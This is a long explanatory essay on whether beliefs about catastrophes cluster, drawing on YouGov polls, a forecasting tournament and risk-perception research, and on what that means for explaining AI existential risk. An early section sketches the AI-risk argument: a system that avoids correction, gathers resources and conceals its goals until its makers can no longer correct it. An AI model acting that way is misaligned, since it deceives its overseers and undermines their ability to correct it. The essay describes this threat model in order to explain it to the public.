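# Do beliefs about catastrophes cluster, and what does that mean for communicating AI risk?

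## What would it mean for catastrophe beliefs to cluster?

A catastrophe belief is a belief that some event is likely to kill a large share of humanity, end civilisation or end the world. People have held such beliefs about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and divine judgement, and more recently about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These beliefs cluster if people who hold one are more likely than other people to hold the rest.

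The question matters in practice to anyone who wants to explain AI existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A listener who hears that AI could end humanity may weigh the argument, or may respond from an existing tendency to expect or dismiss disaster. If that tendency mostly determines the response, better evidence about AI will change few minds, and most of the people who agree would have agreed with a warning about anything.

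### Three kinds of belief

Secular catastrophe beliefs attribute catastrophe to a natural or human cause, such as a nuclear exchange, an engineered virus, extreme warming, or an AI system outside human control. Evidence can count for or against them, and they are usually compatible with believing that people could prevent the event.

Religious end-times beliefs draw on scripture. Pew Research Center gives the Christian example of an expectation that Jesus will return during or after a period of upheaval. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now* describes a survey of 1,409 religiously diverse Americans in which about a third agreed that the world would end within their lifetime. According to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, evangelical Protestants and Muslims in that survey scored highest on the belief that a divine force will bring about the end, and they also tended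 to feel more positively about it. Asking only whether the world will end soon therefore groups a believer who looks forward to the end with a physicist who fears nuclear war. The End of World Beliefs Scale, a 2026 questionnaire, addresses this problem by measuring five features of such beliefs separately.

A conspiracy belief holds that a particular event or condition is the work of powerful people acting together in secret. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) adds that the plot is malevolent. A conspiracy belief need not involve a catastrophe, and some deny one. *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (Tschofenig, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tracked 15 conspiracy narratives on X, formerly Twitter, during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Several implied that the pandemic was less severe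 than reported, claiming that the hospitals were secretly empty, the tests were rigged, or the death counts included car accidents. Another claimed that Bill Gates was plotting to depopulate the planet.

### The argument about AI, and why it needs no plot

The case for AI existential risk is roughly as follows. Several companies are trying to build AI systems that surpass people at planning, research and most other intellectual work. Nobody yet has a reliable way to give such a system exactly the goals its makers intend. A system with other goals would have reason to avoid correction and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. If it were also more capable than the people trying to stop it, they might fail, and humanity could permanently lose control of its future or die out.

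Many researchers dispute this argument and think the outcome very unlikely. But none of its steps involves a secret agreement among powerful people. The companies announce their aims in public, and the harm comes about without anyone wanting it. The warnings are also public. In 2023 many leading technologists signed an open letter that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It would be a conspiracy belief to add that executives know their product will kill everyone and are covering it up, but the argument doesn't depend on that claim.

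Some accounts of AI risk do sound a little like a plot, because in them an AI system conceals its goals until its makers can no longer correct it. Training could produce this concealment, and engineers can test for it, but a listener in a hurry may hear only that a hidden enemy is waiting to act.

### What a correlation is

Two beliefs correlate positively when more people hold both than would by chance, meaning if the beliefs were independent. In that case, the share of people who hold both would equal the share who hold one multiplied by the share who hold the other.

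Suppose a pollster surveys 1,000 people, of whom 300 expect a nuclear catastrophe and 200 expect an AI catastrophe. If the two beliefs were independent, we would expect 0.3 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 60 people to hold both. The numbers below are invented, and those in brackets are the numbers expected under independence.

| | Expect an AI catastrophe | Do not expect one |
|---|---|---|
| Expect a nuclear catastrophe | 120 (60) | 180 (240) |
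| Do not expect one | 80 (140) | 620 (560) |

Twice as many people hold both beliefs as we would expect if the beliefs were independent. The correlation coefficient, which is 0 under independence and 1 when two beliefs always go together, is 0.33. Yet 180 of the 300 people who expect a nuclear catastrophe do not expect an AI one, so many people can hold one belief without the other even when the two are clearly correlated.

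The people who expect neither catastrophe (bottom right) matter as much as those who expect both (top left). There are also 60 more of them than independence predicts, because as long as the row and column totals stay the same, every extra person who expects both comes with an extra person who expects neither. With more dangers, the two extremes stand out further. If 30% of people expected each of five catastrophes, independently, about 168 people in 1,000 would expect none of the five and only about two would expect them all. Clustering would make both groups larger. Discussion tends to focus on people who expect every catastrophe, but people who group AI warnings with failed prophecies are part of the same pattern, and there may be many more of them.

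A set of items forms what psychologists call a positive manifold when every item correlates positively with every other. Ten catastrophe beliefs would form one if all 45 pairs correlated positively, however weakly. The standard example comes from intelligence testing. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* explains that people who do better than average at verbal reasoning also tend to do better than average at numerical reasoning.

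All this describes a population and need not describe how any one person thinks. For example, Americans who support abortion rights also tend to oppose the death penalty. But the psychologist Mark Brandt, whose work Grossmann introduces in *How we connect our political beliefs*, finds that beliefs that go together across a society do not necessarily fit together that way in people's own heads.

### Five explanations

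Beliefs about catastrophes might cluster because they share a cause within the person. A latent factor is an unobserved trait that researchers assume causes the answers to several questions, which would explain why the answers correlate. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"*, recount how Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that scores on different mental tests correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold, and later attributed it to general intelligence. For catastrophe beliefs, the latent factor could be something like general pessimism or a lasting sense of threat. Such explanations can easily be circular. *Conspiracy Mentality Versus Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (2024) discusses this problem for conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to suspect secret plots. Saying that people believe in conspiracy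 theories because they are disposed to believe in them explains little. A trait proposed to explain catastrophe beliefs would likewise need evidence other than the correlations between those beliefs.

In a belief network, by contrast, beliefs influence one another directly, without a common cause. Someone who concludes that governments mishandled a pandemic may more readily believe that they will mishandle AI. The extreme case is a monological belief system, in which each belief serves as evidence for the others. A network can also look like a trait. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) describes how a general factor of intelligence can emerge from densely connected abilities even though nothing real corresponds to it.

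A correlation can also come from sound reasoning, if the dangers depend partly on the same thing. Suppose international institutions are too weak to make rival states hold back dangerous technologies. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and uncontrolled AI then all become more likely, so someone who recognises this weakness should give higher estimates for all three than someone who thinks the institutions are strong. In survey data, the two will look like a doomsayer and a complacent optimist, although both are reasoning consistently and disagree about one fact. If this explains the cluster, beliefs about supervolcanoes should not correlate with the others, because the strength of international institutions doesn't affect how often supervolcanoes erupt.

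Shared information sources could also make these beliefs cluster. Listeners to a podcast that covers nuclear winter one week and AI the next may come to worry about both, while other people may worry about neither. Tschofenig and colleagues found that users who had already endorsed one conspiracy theory took up another at almost twice the rate when four or more of their contacts had recently shared it as when only one had. People choose their contacts, though, so part of that difference may reflect like-minded users finding each other.

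Finally, the survey itself may create the correlation through acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with survey statements regardless of their content. If 10% of respondents agree with everything, and the other 90% agree with each of two unrelated statements 20% of the time, independently, the two statements will correlate at 0.29, nearly as strongly as the beliefs in the table above. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reviews experiments in which Hill and Roberts randomly assigned people to opposite wordings of the same questions and found that acquiescence inflates estimates of conspiracy belief. It also traces a puzzling relationship in the earlier data to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, whom attention checks do not fully screen out.

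More data of the same kind will not always separate these explanations. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, prove this for yes-or-no items. Score each belief xᵢ as +1 if a person accepts it and −1 if not, and let δᵢ stand for its appeal taken alone. In the simplest network, where every belief supports every other equally, the probability of a whole set of answers is proportional to

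exp[Σ δᵢxᵢ + ½(Σ xᵢ)²].

The squared term is largest when a person accepts everything or rejects everything, so this network makes those two extremes more likely. An identity that the mathematician Mark Kac used, exp(a²) = ∫ exp(2aθ − θ²)/√π dθ, removes the square by introducing a new variable, θ. Given θ, each belief depends only on θ and its own appeal. The result is a latent factor model with exactly the same probabilities as the network. Kruis and Maris derive the same distribution a third way, by starting with independent beliefs and looking only at cases in which some joint effect of those beliefs has occurred. Similarly, a survey that recruits from a forum for worried people could find a cluster among beliefs that are independent in the wider population.

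### What happens when one belief changes

The explanations come apart once somebody changes a belief and watches the others. They also give a communicator different advice.

| Explanation | If evidence specific to AI changes a person's view of AI risk | Advice to a communicator |
|---|---|---|
| Latent trait | Other catastrophe beliefs stay put, because the trait has not moved | Expect the trait to set where people start; argue from the specifics of AI |
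| Belief network | Neighbouring beliefs move too, the closest ones most | Choose comparisons with care, since the message will lean on them and may shift them |
| Shared true premise | Other beliefs stay put unless the evidence concerns the premise | State the premise and defend it |
| Shared sources | Other beliefs stay put unless the person stops trusting the source | Find messengers outside the usual channels |
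| Survey artefact | Other beliefs stay put, because nothing linked them | Disregard the correlation and fix the questionnaire |

The closest experiments to this test are about political opinions and conspiracy theories, so they bear on catastrophe beliefs only by analogy. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) had people read one of four libertarian opinion pieces (on railways, the flat tax, veterans' health care or Wall Street) or none, then asked everyone about all four topics. They used two samples of the public and one of political staffers, journalists and other elites. Average opinion moved by 0.22 to 0.42 standard deviations on the article's topic, depending on the sample, and by at most 0.02 on the other topics. The published article reported a pooled spillover of 1.4% of the direct effect, which a later list of *Errata* corrects to −1.7%, still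 indistinguishable from zero.

That null result is weaker evidence than it looks for the public samples, because their opinions on different topics barely correlated in the first place (0.06 and 0.00), so changing one opinion was unlikely to change another. The elites' opinions did correlate, at 0.22, but the estimate for them is too imprecise to exclude a spillover of a quarter of the direct effect. Another experiment in the same article is a better test because the answers correlated more strongly, at roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Mentioning employers' religious convictions made respondents more willing to let employers refuse to hire gay men and lesbians, but answers to four related questions, on same-sex marriage and school prayer, did not clearly change.

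By contrast, *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint* (Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt, 2022) reports two experiments, with about 3,000 Americans each, in which shifting attitudes on terrorism, crime or banking also shifted other attitudes. Attitudes closer to the target in a network that the researchers had mapped beforehand typically shifted more, as we would expect if beliefs form a network. The effects seem to be small, since *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* cites this study together with Coppock and Green's as evidence that changes in one belief do little to related ones.

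Conspiracy beliefs show some spillover too. Costello and colleagues had believers discuss a conspiracy theory of their choice with an AI chatbot that argued against it. Belief in that theory fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group, on a 100-point scale, and average belief in 15 widespread theories fell by about 3 points. The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern over inconsistent screening and errors in the public dataset. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, notes that the researchers report corrected results that match the originals in direction, significance and size. The abstract accompanying the corrected data, which Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, still reports the spillover. Two newer experiments had more mixed results. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as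 they unfold using large language models*, debunked theories about the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. About a month later, their participants were as suspicious as the control group about a new event, a church shooting in Michigan, but scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, a barely significant difference.

A spillover is also harder to interpret than its absence. Coppock and Green point out that if a message changes only the belief it targets, the effect cannot have spread through a wider belief system, whereas a message that changes several beliefs may have acted on each of them directly. The chatbot in the 2024 study encouraged critical thinking as well as supplying facts, so it may have made people less ready to believe in plots generally, without a change in one belief causing a change in another. On present evidence, a communicator should assume that an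 argument about AI will mostly change beliefs about AI.

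## Do people who fear one catastrophe also fear the others?

People who fear one catastrophe tend to fear the others too, far more often than would happen by chance. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult US citizens how concerned they were about each of nine possible causes of human extinction.

| Possible cause of extinction | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
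| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

One respondent in ten was concerned about all nine, and 17% were concerned about none. If the nine concerns were independent, the share of people with all of them would be the product of the nine percentages:

0.66 × 0.66 × 0.53 × 0.52 × 0.46 × 0.42 × 0.37 × 0.31 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0007

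That is 0.07%, or less than one person in a sample of 1,000, and YouGov found about 100. The share with no concerns would be the product of the nine remainders:

0.34 × 0.34 × 0.47 × 0.48 × 0.54 × 0.58 × 0.63 × 0.69 × 0.75 ≈ 0.003

That makes about three people, and YouGov found about 170.

These gaps are so large partly because a moderate correlation compounds over nine items. A simple model better shows how closely any two fears go together. Suppose each person's worry about a danger is the sum of a general level of worry and a separate reaction to that danger, both following a bell curve, and the person reports concern when the sum passes some threshold. If these sums correlate at 0.7 for every pair of dangers, the model predicts that about 12% of people will be concerned about all nine and about 16% about none, close to the real figures. The yes-or-no answers for a typical pair, such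 as AI and pandemics, would then correlate at nearly 0.5.

People who feared all of the dangers and people who feared none were both much more common than chance would predict, but 73% of respondents were concerned about some dangers and not others. The average respondent was concerned about four.

### How much of this could the questionnaire produce?

Some of the nine items overlap. Many people would expect a world war to be fought with nuclear weapons, and the two items drew identical levels of concern. If every respondent gave the same answer to both, the expected share who fear all nine would rise only to 0.1%, and the share who fear none to 0.8%. A much more extreme assumption is that everyone who fears aliens also fears infertility, everyone who fears infertility also fears asteroids, and everyone who fears asteroids also fears an act of God. Adding it raises the expected shares to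 2.1% and 2.4%, still far below the observed 10% and 17%.

Acquiescence could explain more of the clustering. YouGov asked people how concerned they were, not whether they agreed with a statement, but some people may still lean towards "concerned" whatever the danger. If 10% of respondents answered that way every time, they would account for the whole group with nine concerns. They would barely affect the group with none, whose expected share would rise from 0.3% to 0.6%. To bring that share to 17%, a further 17% of respondents would have to say "not concerned" every time. People who hurry through a questionnaire giving one answer to everything could produce both groups, but they would have to make up 27% of the sample. Some of that 27% were probably careless, but others must have meant what they said, since a thoughtful person who considers humanity very hard to wipe out would also report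 no concern nine times.

People may differ in their general level of worry, or about a quarter of them may have given the same answer to every item. The two extremes alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but the correlations between pairs of risks could. If 27% of respondents gave the same answer to every item and the rest answered each item independently, concern about AI and concern about pandemics would correlate at about 0.27, compared with nearly 0.5 if people differ in their general level of worry.

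Naming a danger also seems to create concern about it. Before mentioning any particular cause, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Only 17% were concerned about none of the nine causes it then listed, so at least 40% of the sample must have expressed concern about a specific cause of extinction but not about extinction in general. YouGov compares this to the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. People who had never thought about extinction by infertility may have answered from their mood or their previous answers, which would make answers about different causes correlate more strongly than people's settled opinions do.

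The share concerned about AI was 46% both in this poll and in a YouGov poll of 20,810 adults earlier the same month, despite differences in the questions. Respondents to the earlier poll had first seen a question that quoted warnings of "profound risks to society and humanity". The later poll left out that question, and the 10% who thought AI could not possibly end humanity were not asked how concerned they were.

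Age explains a little of the clustering. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over, and the gap was about as wide for climate change, asteroids, aliens, acts of God and infertility. But even if half the country answered like the youngest group and half like the oldest, age would make two such concerns correlate at only about 0.09. The young and the old were equally concerned about nuclear weapons and world war. That is hard to explain if one general trait drives all nine fears, because young people should then have worried more about nuclear war too. Similarly, frequent users of AI tools were much more likely than people who never use them to fear extinction by AI (63% against 37%), but almost equally likely to fear nuclear weapons (70% against 69%).

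### Concern and expectation

People can worry about a catastrophe they consider unlikely, or expect one without worrying about it. In the same poll, 62% of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Some of the difference is probably due to believers who look forward to that event. Counting people's fears will therefore miss some of their beliefs about catastrophes.

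It will also include many people who think catastrophe is unlikely. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, and thought it would have to be around 30% before prevention became society's highest priority. Participants still considered prevention a priority that deserved far more resources than it gets. Because these estimates cover extinction from any cause, they cannot show whether separate beliefs cluster. But they suggest that many people who told YouGov they were concerned about four or five causes would call all of them unlikely.

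### A survey format that hides clustering

A British survey seems at first to contradict the American poll. In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults to name, without a list of suggestions, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years (*British public perception of existential risks*, 2024). They estimate that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% cosmic events such as asteroids, and 9% AI. They also looked at which answers went together and found no association that they considered both robust and interesting.

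This result is poor evidence against clustering, because the format removes most of what a researcher would be looking for. Someone who fears everything and someone who thinks extinction almost impossible both have three spaces to fill, so their answers can look identical. The limit also makes it impossible for every cause to correlate positively with every other. Let xᵢ be 1 if a person names cause i and 0 if not. When everyone names exactly three causes, the sum of all the xᵢ is 3 for each person, and a quantity that never varies cannot correlate with anything. For any cause i, it follows that

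Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −Var(xᵢ).

The right-hand side is negative, so every cause must correlate negatively with at least one other. If people picked three of ten causes at random, each pair of causes would correlate at −0.11.

Elsey and Moss tried two corrections. They transformed the answers of the 1,302 people who named exactly three causes to reduce the built-in negative correlation. They also shuffled the data 1,000 times, keeping the popularity of each cause and the number of causes each person named, and checked which pairs occurred more or less often than in the shuffled versions. The clearest result was that people seldom named near-synonyms together. Those who wrote "nuclear war" seldom also wrote "war", and those who named climate change seldom also named pollution. People who named nuclear weapons were somewhat more likely to name cosmic events as well, though Elsey and Moss warn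 against reading much into this. These corrections can show that two causes are unusually closely associated, but they cannot recover each person's overall level of worry, which the survey did not record.

The limit can mislead in other ways. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI. Elsey and Moss suggest this may be because those voters seldom named climate change, which left room for another answer. They recommend asking people to rate every danger on a list, although a list can prompt answers that people wouldn't have given on their own. When YouGov gave British respondents a list in 2023 and let them choose up to three causes, about 17% chose AI, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted a year later. Some of those who chose it may never have considered it, and others may have been embarrassed to raise it themselves.

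### Do forecasters show the same pattern?

People who have spent months studying the dangers should be less swayed by mood or by a questionnaire. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and related subjects, and "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of predicting events a year or two ahead. They gave probabilities first alone, then in separate teams of specialists and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing other teams' forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the population to below 5,000.

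According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the forecasts were "highly correlated across topics". Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. The announcement gives no coefficient, so we can't use it to compare the strength of this pattern with that in the American poll. It also reports that the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, which is another sign of a general tendency.

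Part of the correlation could come from how people use numbers. Someone who never writes a probability below 1% will appear to fear every catastrophe. Readers of the announcement discussed an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied, in a personal capacity, that the format probably mattered less to tournament participants, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would still produce a correlation.

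Pooling experts and superforecasters could also produce a correlation between estimates for different dangers. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. If one group gives higher estimates for most dangers, the combined sample will show a correlation even if there is none within either group. The experts were also more likely to have attended an effective altruism meetup (about 42%, compared with 9% of the superforecasters). Members of that movement have long discussed AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together as threats to humanity's survival, so shared sources of information could account for some of the clustering.

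### Are the experts just more pessimistic?

If general pessimism explained the experts' higher estimates, those estimates should be higher for every danger. The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, gives the relevant figures in *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
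| AI | 3% | 0.38% | about 8 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 0.07% | about 7 |
| Natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | almost the same | about 1 |

Karger had thought the experts might be more worried about everything, but takes the last row as evidence that they were not. That row also counts against the idea that experts avoid very small numbers, since they gave an estimate of 0.004%.

The institute's announcement says that the two groups were furthest apart on AI, but this is based on percentage points. The gap in the table is 2.6 points for AI and 0.4 for nuclear weapons, yet the two gaps are nearly equal when measured as ratios. The ratio seems more informative about clustering, because a person who thinks the world is fragile might reasonably multiply all the human-made risks by a similar factor. On this reading, AI is not a special case that makes otherwise sober experts alarmist,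 since nuclear specialists' estimates exceeded the superforecasters' by almost the same factor.

However, the AI figure in the first two rows comes from AI specialists and the nuclear figure from nuclear specialists. People who think a danger is serious are also more likely to make a career of studying it. The table therefore shows that specialists worry more about their own subject than superforecasters do, but it doesn't show that any one person worries about everything.

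There are two good explanations for why the gap disappears for natural causes. Karger suggests to Rodriguez and Harris that the correlated forecasts may reflect different beliefs about how fragile the world is, such as whether regulators generally respond well to new dangers. That would explain why the groups agree about asteroids, which regulators don't affect. But Astral Codex Ten points out that the groups agreed wherever there was clear past data, as with global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares emergencies, and began to diverge on things that had never happened, such as global nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If so, temperament may matter only where there is little past data. Agreement about asteroids fits both explanations, because asteroids are both natural and well documented. A natural danger with almost no record would be a better test. If people who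 give high estimates for AI also give high estimates for that danger, temperament is the more likely cause.

One danger can also make another more likely. In a later project on AI risk, the more worried participants said they would change their estimates considerably depending on whether two major powers fought a war lasting at least a year before 2030. Karger thinks they may have expected such a war to speed up investment in AI, and notes that more capable AI could increase biological risks. Anyone who expects a great-power war therefore has a reason to give higher estimates for nuclear, AI and biological risks, even if they aren't pessimistic by nature.

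### What months of argument revealed

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes that later project, which brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. Half were experts worried about AI, and half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The researchers asked them for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. After eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls, the worried group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The project shows what the two groups disagreed about, but it cannot show how common either view is or how it correlates with other beliefs, because the researchers deliberately chose people who disagreed.

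The two groups disagreed very little about how capable AI would become. Both put the chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 at around 90%. Even the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe damage to humanity within the next thousand years, defined to include large falls in population or well-being, while the worried group gave 40%. The groups differed much more about speed. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

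Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this to broader views of the world. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and was more willing to accept where a long argument led. Either starting point would presumably affect a person's view of engineered pandemics as well as AI. If so, some of what looks like general pessimism is a disagreement about what counts as good evidence for something that has never happened. One of the most informative things either group could learn was whether its own peers had changed their minds. The researchers think this is mainly because people assume that someone they trust who changes their mind has seen new evidence.

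### How the early forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four tests of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave 24.6%.

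With green technology, the errors went the other way. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also more optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. So they expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, both in a technology many of them feared and in two that most people would welcome. These are only a handful of questions, but a general expectation of rapid technological change would fit the experts' answers better than a general expectation of disaster.

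Accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks, whether from AI or anything else. People who gave high estimates for everything were therefore neither better nor worse forecasters on the questions that could be checked. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published paper on the tournament, adds that the strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. This is evidence against a general temperament that affects every prediction. The researchers' interpretation is that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they don't expect to be proved wrong soon.

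### How strong is the clustering?

The poll suggests that a typical pair of fears among the American public correlates at between 0.27 and 0.5. The lower figure applies if the extremes come from blanket answers, and the higher if they come from a general level of worry. Even at 0.5, whether someone fears pandemics would account for only about a quarter of the variation in whether they fear AI. For forecasters, the direction of the correlation is clear, but the only evidence of its strength is the word "highly".

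None of these studies can show whether the clustering reflects a latent trait or a belief network. Nor do they show how much of the clustering among the public comes from careless responses or from bad feeling about one danger spreading to others. Among forecasters, it is unclear how much comes from a shared premise, community or way of using numbers. The tournament's organisers paid participants to persuade one another and recorded their forecasts at each stage, which could have shown how a person's other estimates move when one changes, but very few people changed their minds.

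## Why do worries rise together, and do they crowd one another out?

Research on risk perception offers two opposite predictions about how a new fear affects people's other worries. In affect generalization, bad feeling about one danger spreads to judgements of unrelated dangers. If this effect is strong, the other worries should grow. The finite pool of worry hypothesis holds that people can worry only so much, so a new concern displaces an old one. If that is right, a campaign about AI could make people less concerned about pandemics or the climate.

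### Sad stories and estimates of danger

The classic evidence for affect generalization comes from the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, who published it in full in 1983. *Affect and the Perception of Risk* (Tversky and Johnson, 1981) summarises the first three experiments. Participants, who thought they were in a study of newspaper reporting, read a graphic account of one person's death, from leukaemia for example. The story gave almost no information about how common such deaths are, but readers reported feeling much more depressed than a control group that had not read one. Later, in a questionnaire that seemed separate, everyone estimated how many people die from various causes. Some causes resembled the one in the story, as stomach cancer resembles leukaemia, and others, such as tornadoes and plane crashes, were unrelated to it.

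Readers' estimates for all the causes of death were about 40% higher than the control group's, regardless of similarity to the story. A single death is little evidence of how often people die that way, so the story should have made no difference. If readers had generalised from it, we might expect them to raise their estimates for leukaemia and perhaps other cancers, but not for tornadoes. The third experiment added questions about divorce and bankruptcy, and a new story in which a series of bad things happened to the main character without any mention of death or danger. Estimates rose in almost the same way. Tversky and Johnson concluded that readers were responding to the mood the story put them in and not to its content, which would explain why similarity didn't matter. The 1983 article added a happy story, which lowered all the estimates.

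Later work suggests that this effect depends on the emotion and on whether people know what caused it. *The Influencing Mechanism of Incidental Emotions on Risk Perception* reports that people in a negative emotional state overestimated risk. But in the first experiment of *Powder Fever and Its Impact on Decision-Making in Avalanche Terrain*, films about skiing changed viewers' emotions without changing their judgements of risk. A review, *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, notes that fear and anger affect risk judgements differently, and that people who have to name their emotion think about its cause and no longer let it affect unrelated judgements. A message that makes people angry with AI companies may therefore affect their estimates of other risks differently from one that frightens them.

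Passing moods probably explain very little of the clustering in surveys. Suppose half the people in a sample are in a mood that raises all their estimates by 40%, and that estimates of each danger otherwise vary independently, typically by a factor of three in either direction. On a logarithmic scale, mood contributes a shared variance of (½ ln 1.4)² ≈ 0.03, compared with (ln 3)² ≈ 1.2 from everything else. Two dangers would then correlate at about 0.02, whereas a typical pair of fears in YouGov's nine-cause poll probably correlates at between 0.27 and 0.5. Correlations that high would require people to differ in something larger or more lasting than the mood a newspaper story creates.

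### People who see risk everywhere, and hazards that everyone dreads

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg proposed that some people rate almost any hazard as riskier than other people do, a difference he called risk sensitivity. The idea fits the surveys, but like other explanations based on latent traits, it can become circular.

A general sensitivity to risk would raise every worry, so it cannot explain why some worries rise together much more than others. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, a 2020 study by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, reports in its supplement on 5,059 Americans surveyed early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Among people of similar age, income, education and politics, each extra point of worry about COVID-19 went with 0.49 extra points of worry about climate change, 0.17 about the economy, 0.07 about immigration and 0.01 about illegal immigration, the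 last indistinguishable from zero.

Worries may rise together partly because some dangers have more in common than others. Paul Slovic and other psychologists had people rate hazards on qualities such as how familiar and how controllable they seem, and found that two dimensions summarised most of the answers. Hazards high in dread, such as nuclear fallout and nerve gas, seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. Hazards high in unknown risk, such as genetic engineering, seem new, and their harms are hard to detect. The AI catastrophe that researchers warn about would presumably score high on both, since it would be worldwide, beyond human control and without precedent.

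These dimensions describe hazards, so they don't by themselves show that people who fear one hazard in a region of the map also fear the others there. But if people respond to these qualities, fear of AI should correlate more strongly with fear of engineered viruses, which are also new and hard to detect, than with fear of world war, which is familiar. *Credible Threat* found that Americans in 2020 considered the coronavirus and climate change similar in many ways. That may partly explain why worry about one correlated with worry about the other, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that seeing the two as related did not fully account for the link.

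### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber developed the finite pool of worry hypothesis in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. She reasoned that worry uses up limited emotional resources and that immediate threats take priority over distant ones.

In an early test, Weber and colleagues asked Argentine farmers to plan a season's crops in two scenarios, one of which included a forecast of bad weather. The forecast made the farmers more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political situation was the same in both. In each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47. However, Ekinci and van Lange (2023) point out in *Lost in between crises* that only 14 farmers took part. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation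 of −0.50 runs from about −0.81 to 0.04, so even the direction is uncertain.

Opinion polls seemed to support the hypothesis too. The share of Americans who considered climate change a very serious problem fell from 47% in 2006 to 35% in 2009, as the financial crisis took hold. But Ekinci and van Lange note that political messages about climate change were also shifting in those years, which could explain the fall.

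### What happened to climate worry during the pandemic

COVID-19 was a much larger test, because it gave almost everyone a serious new worry within a few weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020, about three months into the United Kingdom's lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change is, the average answer did not clearly change. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents also became very slightly more convinced that climate change is real and caused by people. In the middle of the lockdown, 55% said climate change was a bigger threat to the future of the world than COVID-19, and 33% said the reverse.

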